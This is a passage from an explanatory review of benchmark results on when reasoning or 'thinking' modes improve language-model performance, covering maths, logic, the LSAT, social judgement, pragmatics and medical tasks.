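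Thinking also helps with formal specifications, precise statements of what a program must do that software can verify. *LiveFMBench* (2026) reports that thinking improved every model tested on every measure. The relative gains ranged from 19% to 2,466%. The largest was possible only because the model almost always failed without thinking.

On maths, however, a thinking mode may add little beyond an ordinary chain of thought. Ariel and colleagues tested eight open models with switchable thinking, seven of them from Qwen:

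| Condition | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, forced | 43.1 | 39.6 |
| Direct answer, requested | 56.6 | 53.3 |
| Thinking off, prompted to write steps | 95.5 | 90.2 |
| Thinking on | 84.6 | 85.5 |

Thinking scored lower than prompted steps partly because more than a tenth of the thinking runs hit their limit of 30,720 tokens and counted as wrong. The models with few such runs did about as well with thinking as with prompted steps on GSM8K, and better on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. But when the researchers cut the thinking runs off at 3,072 tokens, the limit they had set for prompted steps, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 51.7%.

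Thinking doesn't always help with algorithmic tasks. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters. Thinking made almost no difference to Gemma 4 31B on four tasks where the model was already close to perfect. Qwen 3.6 27B did worse with thinking, and unreadable answers weren't the cause. Given one exemplar, it scored about 90% without thinking. Its chance-corrected agreement with the correct answers fell from 0.91 to 0.77 when it thought first. Long reasoning evidently gives a model chances to make mistakes in a simple operation it can already do.

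The most direct contrast between logic and reading comes from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on 1,037 questions with thinking on and off. Thinking raised overall accuracy by 3.4 points for GPT-5 and 2.5 points for Claude. Claude gained 3.9 points in logical reasoning but only 0.2 in reading comprehension.

Those gains are much smaller than the ones on counting, but the models had few errors left to fix. On a separate official test of 77 questions, Claude scored 88% in logical reasoning and 96% in reading without thinking, so the near-zero gain in reading could be partly a ceiling effect. Thinking never turned a right answer into a wrong one on that test. At least one strong newer model does benefit on short verbal arguments, whereas written steps brought no average gain in either of these LSAT sections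 in the experiments by Sprague and colleagues on models from 2023 and 2024.

Effort levels allow a similar comparison. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested models on questions that a program can score:

| Model and setting | Following instructions | Instructions over several turns | Questions about long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 70.2 | 90.9 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5, low | 82.5 | 91.3 | 79.1 |
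| GPT-5, high | 88.6 | 93.7 | 79.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking off | 75.0 | 93.3 | 88.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking on | 70.6 | 93.7 | 89.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, thinking off | 68.9 | 91.7 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, thinking on | 70.2 | 91.3 | 82.8 |

With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 gained 18 points at following instructions but only about 3 points on each of the other tests. Two thirds of the 18-point gain came from the first increase in effort. Claude Sonnet 4, however, did slightly worse at following instructions with thinking on. The effect of reasoning can depend on how a developer trained the model, even for the same kind of task and scoring method.

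### Facts, emotions and everyday meaning

Thinking usually helps on factual questions, as earlier comparisons on trivia showed. Zhao and colleagues found that turning it on improved most models on SimpleQA and even more on FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts. Part of the gain comes from models answering more questions, which can raise accuracy even if they recall facts no better. GPT-5 declined to answer 75% of the FRAMES questions at minimal effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined more than 58% with thinking off.

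Results on social judgements are mixed. *PerSo* (2026) tested how well three sizes of Qwen 3.5 judge what people in realistic persuasion scenarios feel, believe, intend and do. Thinking raised scores on emotions from 35.8% to 41.3% for the 35-billion-parameter model and from 41.0% to 48.8% for the 397-billion-parameter model. All three models did worse on intentions with thinking, and the 35-billion-parameter model fell from 73.8% to 66.5%. Predictions of behaviour improved for the smallest model but got worse for the two larger ones.

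Judging by the fractions in these scores, each dimension probably has 400 questions. If so, the largest changes are only a little more than two standard errors, and the pattern could look different in another sample. *PerSo* explains the pattern by saying that emotions are implicit in the text and reward careful interpretation, while the other dimensions are stated more openly. This explanation came after the fact, but the gain on emotions still counts against the idea that thinking can never help with human judgement.

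Thinking may do more harm when the right answer depends on how people normally use words. Most people who hear that "some of the guests left" assume that some stayed, although the sentence would still be strictly true if everyone had left. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) found that thinking moves models towards the literal reading of "some" and "or", both in Qwen models of several sizes and in models from other developers. One explanation discussed in the paper is that a thinking model treats an ordinary question as a logic problem. On a benchmark scored by what people would say, the literal answer would often count as an error. Applying the but-for test to causal stories leads to the same kind of mistake.

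The length of a model's reasoning also matters. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on three benchmarks about what people believe, want or feel, and found that the reasoning models were not reliably better. Ordinary models did improve when told to write out steps, so a moderate number of steps can apparently help with these questions even where a very long chain doesn't.

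### When "off" doesn't mean off

Models often keep reasoning when thinking is switched off, although all these comparisons assume that they stop. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) examines this in Qwen 3 and DeepSeek models by measuring how often the text before the answer is empty and how often it contains explicit inferences.

Ariel and colleagues found that Qwen4-Max, with its thinking mode off and a request for the answer alone, still gave long answers to 79% of the MATH-500 questions. All 80 of its long answers sampled from maths problems contained a reasoning step. Under this setup, written steps appeared to add only 2.7 points, but they added 16.0 when the researchers forced a direct answer.

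Leftover reasoning like this mainly shrinks the gain on maths, so it can make the divide look narrower than it is. It is also getting harder to avoid, because the current flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can no longer be run with reasoning switched off.

### Telling a reasoning model to think step by step

An instruction to think step by step adds almost nothing to a model that already does so. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested the instruction in *Prompting Science Report 2* (2025), using eight models and 198 graduate-level science questions, each asked 25 times per prompt. Models not trained to reason improved modestly on average, but their answers varied more between attempts, so they became less reliable on some questions they had always got right. Reasoning models improved only marginally and took 20% to 80% longer to respond.

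That test used one benchmark, so it can't show whether the instruction helps more on some kinds of task than on others. A review of published claims by Ariel and colleagues found similar results in other research. Khan (2025) found that a prompt with extra constraints on the reasoning helped GPT-4o but did worse than plain step-by-step prompting on GPT-5. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that examples in the prompt consistently lowered the performance of its reasoning model R1, and recommended leaving them out. Preet and colleagues (2026) found only small gains from prompting techniques, while switching reasoning on added 2.1 to 12.7 points, depending on the model.

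The lack of a further gain doesn't mean that reasoning has stopped being useful to these models, since they reason under both prompts.

### A gap in training, or nothing to gain?

One of two explanations for why reasoning models still do poorly on judgement tasks is that they get less practice at these tasks in training. Reinforcement learning requires a score for each attempt. A program can easily check a sum, a piece of code or a seating plan, but it is much harder to check whether a caption is funny.

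Training on checkable problems carries over to BBEH to some extent. *ReSyn* (2026) trained a model of roughly 7 billion parameters on automatically generated puzzles with programs to check the answers. Its BBEH accuracy rose by about 27% in relative terms, to 14.3%. The original model had done worse than always giving the most common answer to each task. But an overall score this low is weak evidence about how the model handles humour or sarcasm.

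Medical conversations provide a more relevant test. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model built from Gemma 4 31B, with separately trained versions that do and don't think. HealthBench scores their replies to health questions against criteria written by doctors. Here is how far the thinking version was ahead, before and after the medical training:

| Test | Lead from thinking, before | Lead from thinking, after |
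|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 0.9 | 9.6 |
| HealthBench Professional | 4.1 | 9.0 |

Before the medical training, thinking barely helped on the harder test, even in a model that scores 74.4% on BBEH. Afterwards, it added almost 10 points. So the right training can increase a small gain from thinking, which isn't necessarily a fixed property of the task.

The second explanation is that there is often nothing useful to write down. If so, better training would improve a model's judgement, but it would improve direct answers about as much as answers with thinking. The KMed results partly support this too. On HealthBench Hard, the version without thinking gained 18.9 points, about two thirds of the thinking version's 27.7. On four sets of multiple-choice medical questions, the thinking version hardly changed while the version without thinking gained up to 2.5 points, so the advantage of thinking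 shrank.

HealthBench is also an easy test for the first explanation, because its criteria reward a reply for being complete, admitting uncertainty and asking for missing information. A model can go through these points one by one in its reasoning, as it can with a murder suspect's motive, means and opportunity, but there is no similar checklist for choosing the funniest cartoon caption.

An experiment on captions or sarcasm could help distinguish the two explanations. Researchers would train two copies of a model on the same human ratings, allowing only one to think before answering, and test both on new examples. If the thinking copy did much better, neglected training would explain much of the present gap. If both improved equally, written steps would add little to the judgement itself.
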